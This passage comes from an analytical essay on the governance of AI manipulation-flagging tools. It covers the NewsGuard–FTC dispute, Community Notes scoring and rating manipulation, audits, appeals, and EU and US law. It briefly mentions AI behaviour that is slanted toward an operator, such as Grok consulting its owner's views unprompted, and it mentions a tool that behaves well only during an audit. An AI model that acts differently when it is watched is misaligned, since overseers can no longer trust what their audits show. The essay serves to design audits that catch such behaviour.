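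The FTC withdrew its demand for records on 16 April, telling the court that the settlements had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its position worse. District Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's measures for the time being because the company had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard's lawyers argued its appeal on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed the lawyers on what harm the FTC had caused.

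The FTC and NewsGuard each describe a form of capture. The FTC says a few agencies adopted one standard, and rating firms used it to decide which publishers could earn money. NewsGuard says a badly rated publisher persuaded a regulator to stop agencies from using the ratings. Both accounts could be partly true. The FTC's depends on whether the agencies set the standard, and Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* argues that advertisers set it themselves in their contracts. The later orders do let agencies apply news ratings when an advertiser explicitly asks for them.

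The demand, the legal costs and the restrictions on agencies are observed harms to NewsGuard. The FTC's motive, the amount of business NewsGuard has lost and the alleged harm to conservative publishers are in dispute. I find the worry about government pressure better supported so far, because the FTC imposed its restrictions by public order, while nobody has proved the alleged boycott in court.

Steven Brill, one of NewsGuard's chief executives, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "We have a constitutional right to be biased", but maintained that the company was apolitical. Both claims can be true. A government may have no right to demand that a rating company prove its neutrality, but readers and advertisers still need that proof before they rely on the ratings.

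Outside pressure could probably change a flagging model's judgments more easily than a newsroom's. To treat Newsmax more gently, NewsGuard would have to persuade journalists who could object, resign or talk to a reporter, while a model's operator could add one line to its instructions.

### Governments as authors, regulators and users

Governments already control some parts of this process. Estonia's language institute set the questions for a benchmark, the European Commission's research centre helped to write the 23-label scheme, and the FTC restricted who could act on news ratings. These examples all fall short of a government running a flagging model on its own citizens' posts. A government that did this could write the definitions, set the threshold and decide the appeals, and the people it flagged might never find out.

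If a government scanned 10 million posts a day for manipulation and one in 1,000 deserved a flag, a model with 80% recall and a 4% false-positive rate would correctly flag 8,000 posts and wrongly flag 399,600. About 98% of the flags would be wrong. Officials couldn't investigate 400,000 people a day, so they would have to choose whom to investigate, and they could choose their critics while citing the model as a neutral reason. A better model would flag fewer innocent people, but it would not help if the label scheme itself counted criticism of the government as manipulation.

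This harm is a prediction based on assumed numbers, and the Estonian, Grok and NewsGuard cases don't show how often governments use models this way. Private operators are less tempted to do the same, and their readers can usually stop using the tool.

### Whether reliable flags reward honesty

Forethought's case for building these tools is that reliable flags would reward honesty. If readers can see which writers mislead them, misleading becomes less profitable. The argument is plausible, and a little algebra shows what it requires. Let g be what a writer gains from a misleading sentence, c what a flag costs the writer, r the tool's recall and f its false-positive rate. A misleading sentence is worth g − r × c on average. An honest one gains nothing extra and still carries a risk of a wrong flag, so it is worth −f × c. Honesty pays when:

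(r − f) × c > g

The reward for honesty therefore comes from the gap between recall and the false-positive rate. Suppose a misleading sentence attracts 100 extra readers and a flag drives away 300. The gap then has to be more than 33 percentage points. Some of the tools described earlier would pass and others would not:

| Tool and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Gap | Honesty pays? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
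| llm-court-01, Touché arguments | 78% | 17% | 61 points | Yes |
| GPT-4o, news sentences | 94% | 45% | 49 points | Yes |
| ModernBERT, fallacies and matched sound arguments | about 85% | 59% | about 26 points | No |
| Organisers' baseline, Touché arguments | 77% | 77% | Under 1 point | No |

With the last tool, an honest writer is flagged as often as a dishonest one and may as well take the 100 readers.

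Nobody has measured well how much a flag harms a writer (c). People are less willing to share posts labelled as propaganda, which suggests that the harm is real. But if a writer's audience distrusts the tool, c could be close to zero, and no level of accuracy would make honesty the better strategy for the writer.

Capture weakens the incentive to be honest on both sides. Suppose an operator favors its allies, so that the tool catches 20% of their misleading sentences and wrongly flags 5% of their fair ones. For opponents, the rates are 95% and 65%. The gap between the two rates is 15 points for allies and 30 for opponents, both below 33. Allies can mislead with little risk, while opponents are flagged so often that honesty hardly protects them. Forethought's argument therefore supports building accurate, even-handed tools, but not captured ones, however high their recall.

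### Power over belief

The main argument against a central tool, which Forethought also makes, is that its operator could influence what millions of people believe. Forethought's essay *AI for AI for Epistemics*, about tools that help people work out what is true, warns of "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so a product that becomes popular early can be hard to replace even if it doesn't deserve its position. Someone with an agenda might build a tool that only appears neutral. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre product will become established first and then recommend itself over better rivals.

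It treats lock-in as the central concern for tools that track misinformation, and predicts that automation will make the problem worse. Building a good tool of this kind now takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI takes over the development work, computing power becomes the scarcer resource, and irresponsible organisations can buy it as easily as responsible ones.

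Lock-in is still a prediction for flagging models. LogicLens had 29 users in March 2026, far too few to control public belief. A flagging feature turned on by default in a popular browser or social network could reach enough people to do so much sooner, since they wouldn't have to choose it.

Forethought argues that careful developers who decline to build such tools may leave the field to worse developers, because some product will gain the early advantage anyway. I find this persuasive as a reason to build a tool, but it gives little reason to trust the builder, since a captured vendor could make the same argument.

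Having several tools would limit any one operator's power, though less than their number suggests. If their errors overlap as much as those of the strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested, ten tools are equivalent to about two independent ones. If all ten run on the same underlying model, one update to it could change every verdict at once. Having separate operators helps more against secret changes to a tool's instructions. If nine tools flag the water company's notice and the tenth, which the company pays for, does not, a reporter has a reason to ask why.

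Competition also has a drawback, because readers can pick a tool that flags only the other side. They can already choose newspapers that way, however, and a tool they chose has less power over them than one a platform applies without asking. The advertising dispute shows the difference. A reader who disagrees with a NewsGuard rating can ignore it, but if agencies use that rating to decide where to place advertisements, a poorly rated publisher loses money even if its readers have never seen the rating.

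## Keeping the definitions open to challenge

The Harwick council would struggle to exempt its own notices from flags if residents could read every version of the tool's instructions, test the model and get wrong flags withdrawn. Readers could also switch to another tool or help write the definitions. These arrangements protect against different kinds of capture, and a determined operator can get around any one of them.

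### Published definitions and version histories

A version history shows the old and new wording of each published definition and the date of each change. If an exemption for council notices appeared the day after the library vote, a reporter could see that and ask why.

The social network X keeps such a history for Community Notes, its system for attaching readers' corrections to posts. On 18 March 2025, X logged a change to the model that can delay a doubtful note for up to three hours. The model would now factor in sudden bursts of ratings, among other things, and anyone could compare the new code with the old. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) scored thousands of notes for *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* and could name the exact version of the code they used, so anyone who gets different scores can check whether the code has changed.

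A published definition may still differ from the one in use. Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions even though nothing in its prompt mentioned doing so. A trained classifier's label scheme is an even weaker guide to the definition it applies. The operator should therefore attach a version number to every flag and let outsiders rerun that version on the same texts. If the results differ from the live flags much more than repeated runs of that version differ from each other, something unpublished is affecting the flags.

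### Audits with access to the model

Someone who sees only a tool's flags could easily miss an exemption that affects one sentence in 500. An auditor who can read the tool's instructions would find it in minutes, and could use the record of edits to find out who added it.

Access largely determines what outsiders can study. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested X's system by running its public code on simulated ratings. They couldn't do the same for Meta or TikTok, which have similar systems but gave no access to their data or algorithms. Even the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, had little information beyond some overall figures that Meta gave it in confidence. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Board relied mostly on research about X and asked Meta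 to give researchers access to its data.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes that independent evaluators check whether an AI system becomes evasive or changes its sources when a question involves its developer's interests. In Harwick, an auditor could submit the same misleading notice twice, once under the name of the water company that pays for the tool and once under the name of a company that doesn't. Forethought also suggests having people with different politics verify the same system, so that more readers have a checker they trust.

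Auditors who want another contract have a reason to be lenient. An audit also covers only the version the auditor saw. If a tool changes every month and is audited once a year, 11 of the 12 versions go unchecked. Short, unannounced tests on a private set of texts would cover more versions for the same money.

### Appeals

A flagged writer often has information the model lacked, for example that a law really does leave a town only two choices. An appeal gets that information to someone who can withdraw the flag.

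On Meta's platforms, writers can appeal against a professional fact-checker's label but not against a community note, even if they think it distorts their meaning. The Oversight Board reports that Meta was considering letting writers request more ratings of a note. That would help if the first raters were unrepresentative, but not if all the raters were missing the same fact.

Appeals favour organised groups, and they can also leave most of the wrong flags in place. Suppose a tool raises 1,000 flags, writers appeal against 100, and the operator withdraws 60. Reviewers then check a random 200 of the 900 unappealed flags and find that 30 are wrong. That suggests about 135 of the 900 are wrong, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected. The operator should also check a random sample of unappealed flags, and should review every flag raised under a rule that a successful appeal shows to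 be bad. Someone other than the rule's author should decide the appeal.

### Competing tools

Bluesky, a rival to X, lets users choose among independent services that label posts. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) describes CrossNote, a prototype that finds Bluesky posts repeating claims already corrected on X and attaches the existing note. Of 340 claims corrected on X, at least 140 also appeared on Bluesky. In a test on the stream of new posts, 72.6% of the matches were right, and the rest would have put notes on posts they didn't fit.

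Those notes concern misleading posts in general, but a flagging model could run as a labelling service in the same way. The prototype also shows that competing services can easily be less independent than they look. CrossNote and Community Notes have different operators, but CrossNote reuses the verdicts of X's raters, so a reader who consulted both would not get a second opinion.

Forethought suggests that groups with different politics could train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether they converge. Convergence would be reassuring only if the groups had used different training data and underlying models. In its later design sketches, Forethought warns that unreliable sources might build rival tools to discredit an honest one, and recommends methods that outsiders can audit. Without such methods, readers would have little basis for choosing between tools except which one agrees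 with them.

### Citizen panels

A citizen panel sets the definitions in place of the operator. The organisers choose residents at random, let them question experts and writers whose text was flagged, and ask them to vote on rules such as whether quoted speech can count as manipulation.

The nearest experiment dealt with a chatbot's principles rather than with flags for manipulation. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them. A model trained on the results showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was about as capable. This shows that a company can train a model on rules from the public. But researchers had to combine the proposals and turn them into training material, which gave them a good deal of influence over the final text.

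A flagging tool's operator would have the same influence, and would also choose which questions to put to the panel. A random panel may also leave out small groups. If a minority makes up 4% of a town, a panel of 50 has a 13% chance of including none of its members (0.96^50). Reserving places would fix that, but someone would have to decide which groups get them.

### Approval by readers who usually disagree

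Community Notes uses a different safeguard, approval from people who don't normally agree. Contributors write short notes giving context for a post, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, a simple majority decided which notes appeared. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents that the platform began to require approval from people with different points of view in March 2022.

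The software models each rating as a sum:

rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint score × note's viewpoint score)

The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoint scores come entirely from past ratings, so two people who usually disagree get scores far apart. On X, left-leaning raters tend to have negative scores and right-leaning raters positive ones. The note term is the approval left over after allowing for generous raters and shared politics.

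Suppose two notes appear under a post about the Harwick library. One points out that the county report names no cause for the fall in scores, and the other calls the council corrupt. Ten people rate both notes. Eight have a viewpoint score of −1 and two have +1. The general average is 0.3 and every rater term is 0.

| | Note about the report | Note attacking the council |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each rating from the eight at −1 | 1 | 1 |
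| Each rating from the two at +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of raters who find it helpful | 100% | 80% |
| Note term | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Note's viewpoint score | 0 | −0.5 |

The second column fits the formula. For the eight raters, 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and for the other two, 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. A majority vote would publish both notes. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main scorer's current thresholds as a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5. The attack on the council fails both tests despite its 80% approval.

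The note about the report isn't visible yet either, because the software pulls the terms of notes with few ratings towards zero. In Laprevotte's approximation, where k is the number of ratings:

adjusted note term = unadjusted note term × k / (k + 8.97)

With ten ratings, an unadjusted term of 0.7 shrinks to 0.37. Two more ratings like the first ten raise it to just over 0.40, and X can show the note. A note with an unadjusted term of 0.5 would need 36 ratings.

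With this adjustment, an extra favourable rating can, oddly, push a note below the threshold. Suppose a thirteenth person, who calls nearly everything helpful and has a rater term of 0.4, also rates the note helpful. Subtracting the general average and the rater term leaves only 0.3 of that rating, so the note's adjusted term falls from 0.401 to 0.396, which is below the threshold.

X also applies other conditions, and since late 2025 it has run a second scorer that can publish notes with fewer ratings. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the main scorer, only 59% of the notes X published met both conditions. That may partly reflect errors in the reconstruction, but it also means the formula alone can't predict every decision.

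### Speed and coverage

X publishes only about 9% of notes, and *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health posts never got enough votes for a verdict. Truong and colleagues cite research in which 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it. The Oversight Board reported that during the 2024 Southport riots in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, and only one received a note.

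The notes that do appear are usually late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that a post's first helpful note takes a median of 15.3 hours to appear and a mean of 65.7. Arora and colleagues cite a median of 18.1 hours, and a half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts. At a steady rate of decay, about 87% of reposts would happen before a note appeared at 18.1 hours. Another study found that notes cut later reposts by 46%, which would prevent only about 6% of all reposts if it applied to the remaining 13%. This estimate is rough, but it explains how notes can work well once attached and still do little to limit the spread of a typical misleading post.

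Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has at least as much support, on eight measures, as five notes X has already published. In a test on 857,256 past notes, the rule would have added 35,945 to those X showed. Among raters X had chosen at random, 85.8% of ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for the notes X showed.

Speed would matter much less for a flagging model if readers approved the definitions instead of each flag. A platform that raises 78,000 flags a day would need 936,000 ratings a day to get 12 for each. Getting 100 ratings for each definition in the 23-label scheme would take 2,300, and a week's delay would do little harm when a rule stays in use for a year. Raters could see a dozen borderline examples with each definition, since people may approve of a rule against "appeals to fear" until they see it applied to a flood warning.

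Agreement across a political divide doesn't prove that a note is accurate. The algorithm used by X, and adapted by Meta, sorts people along a single line. The Oversight Board warns that two rival majorities can agree on a harmful note because they share a prejudice against a minority, and the system may then publish it. The Board's experts saw no technical reason why the software couldn't track several divisions at once.

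### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes on X, but people still decide which notes appear. New systems must pass automated checks on 50 notes. The notes must have working links, avoid abusive language, and address the post's claims without adding opinion. X then limits how many notes each system can propose per day, based on how raters judge its notes.

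The company that runs X owns the largest of these systems. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of the proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at the company. The daily number of displayed notes, from people and AI together, has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived.

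Independent evidence on the quality of AI notes is encouraging. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Centrist and left-leaning raters were about 10 percentage points more favourable to the AI notes, but right-leaning raters were only about one point more favourable. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%, compared with 18% of the human notes), probably because they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

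In a third method, an AI drafts a note and revises it after contributors suggest changes. De and colleagues found that the suggestions made notes more helpful, especially when contributors challenged the draft's main claim. These notes still appeared less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

The company's system uses Grok models, one of them trained on what past raters found helpful. Raters can reject its notes but can't approve notes that nobody has written, so its choice of posts matters. If it rarely wrote notes on posts by the company's owner, the ratings wouldn't show it. That choice matters less because the code is public, the posts come mainly from users' requests, and anyone can write a missing note. The AI had proposed no note for 30% of the posts with a displayed note. A flagging tool in which AI proposes definitions and readers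 approve them would also need to let anyone propose definitions.

### Attempts to game the ratings

Some people organise votes against notes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note as unhelpful. The note stopped being shown publicly after about a day. Ordinary ratings could have caused that, but journalism researchers found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and another.

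In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the notes it targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, no helpful note got through. The system suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest. These figures depend on assumptions about how people rate, so they are better evidence of a weakness than of how often anyone exploits it.

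The opposite attack gets bad notes approved. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates from real data that coordinated accounts could have lifted up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings per note. This estimate covers only the main formula. X has since added a check that uses randomly selected raters, who are much harder to organise in advance.

Protecting notes against suppression can make promotion easier. In Laprevotte's tests, adding the new rule to X's system meant that one established account could suppress 5.6% of targeted notes, down from 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7%, up from 4.0%. Promotion is the greater concern for a public flagging tool, because wrongly approving a slanted definition is usually worse than delaying a good one.

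### European Union law

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act gives writers the most rights when a platform limits the reach of their posts. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its terms must tell the writer why, including whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives users of all but small platforms at least six months to complain, and the platform can't decide the complaint by software alone. Article 21 lets these users take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions aren't binding.

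A highlight that leaves a post's reach unchanged probably doesn't trigger these duties. The Act also gives little help to a newspaper flagged by a third party's browser extension, because the newspaper isn't a user of that service. A writer could therefore have a right to reasons when a social network demotes an article, but not when a popular extension marks every paragraph of it as propaganda.

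Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Every year they must assess risks to free expression and elections, including risks from their moderation systems (Article 34), and undergo an independent audit (Article 37). Approved researchers can request data to study these risks, and regulators can demand an explanation of how an algorithm works (Article 40). Detailed rules on researchers' requests took effect in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

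Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

This definition is of limited use to a flagging model. It covers what AI systems do to people, not what journalists or politicians write, and a model can't find most of its elements in a text. A model could mark the appeal to fear in the insurance assistant's reply, but it couldn't tell from those four sentences whether the resident would otherwise have chosen a cheaper policy, or whether the extra cost amounts to significant harm. A vendor that presents its flags as findings of manipulation "under the AI Act" would be claiming far more than its model can detect.

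### United States law

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. An official who threatened the operator of a flagging tool over how the tool labels government propaganda would probably break that rule.

It is hard to prove that government pressure changed an operator's definitions. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court turned away people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, because they hadn't adequately tied particular decisions to that pressure. An operator that keeps every official request and a dated record of changes to its definitions would give a future challenger much better evidence.

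In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as the platform's own expression. A government can't override those choices just to get a better political balance. A private tool's flags would probably get similar protection. Readers therefore can't use the First Amendment to demand a neutral tool, and have to rely on disclosure and competition.

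The executive branch has acted on alleged bias in both platforms and AI. A January 2025 executive order told federal officials not to take part in unconstitutional censorship, and the next month the Federal Trade Commission began asking the public about "tech censorship". NewsGuard's lawsuit may settle whether the commission's later orders on advertising agencies were themselves unlawful pressure.

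A July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It does not apply to the tools companies sell to the public. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a published label scheme should help a vendor comply. But the agency decides what counts as neutral, and a vendor that depends on federal contracts might soften a definition without anyone asking it to.

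### A reviewer's checklist

An outside reviewer could apply these checks to a flagging model. The first three need only the public tool and its published documents, but most of the others need the operator's cooperation. If the operator refuses, that is worth reporting too.

| Check | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Submit 200 texts from the tool's owner and main customers, and the same texts under other names | A hidden exemption for people who pay for the tool |
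| Swap party names, then compare error rates on each side's texts | Political bias in the model or its definitions |
| Compare jumps in the flag rate with the dates in the version history | An unannounced change, or drift in the underlying model |
| Rerun the published version on 500 texts that the live tool has scored | Instructions or filters that the operator hasn't published |
| Compare the scores with the flags that readers saw | Thresholds or display rules that favour some publishers |
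| Check a random sample of flags that nobody appealed against | Corrections that reach only organised complainants |
| Compare waiting times and results of appeals by type of complainant, and note who decided them | Favoured treatment, or operators judging their own rules |
| Ask who chose the annotators or panel members, and see their votes before discussion | Definitions written by one side |
| Break down approval of each definition by several social groups | Agreement between majorities at a minority's expense |
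| Compare volunteers' ratings with those of people chosen at random | Organised voting |
| Ask for a log of requests from governments, owners and advertisers | Outside pressure on the definitions |
| Repeat the tests without notice after the next update | A tool that behaved well only for the audit |

A reviewer with one day should start by testing the tool on the owner's texts. This takes little work, needs no permission, and checks the texts where a captured operator would gain most from biased flagging. If the tool treats the owner's notices like everyone else's, the reviewer can move on to the version history. Otherwise, the operator should have to explain each difference, with supporting records, before anyone relies on the tool's flags.
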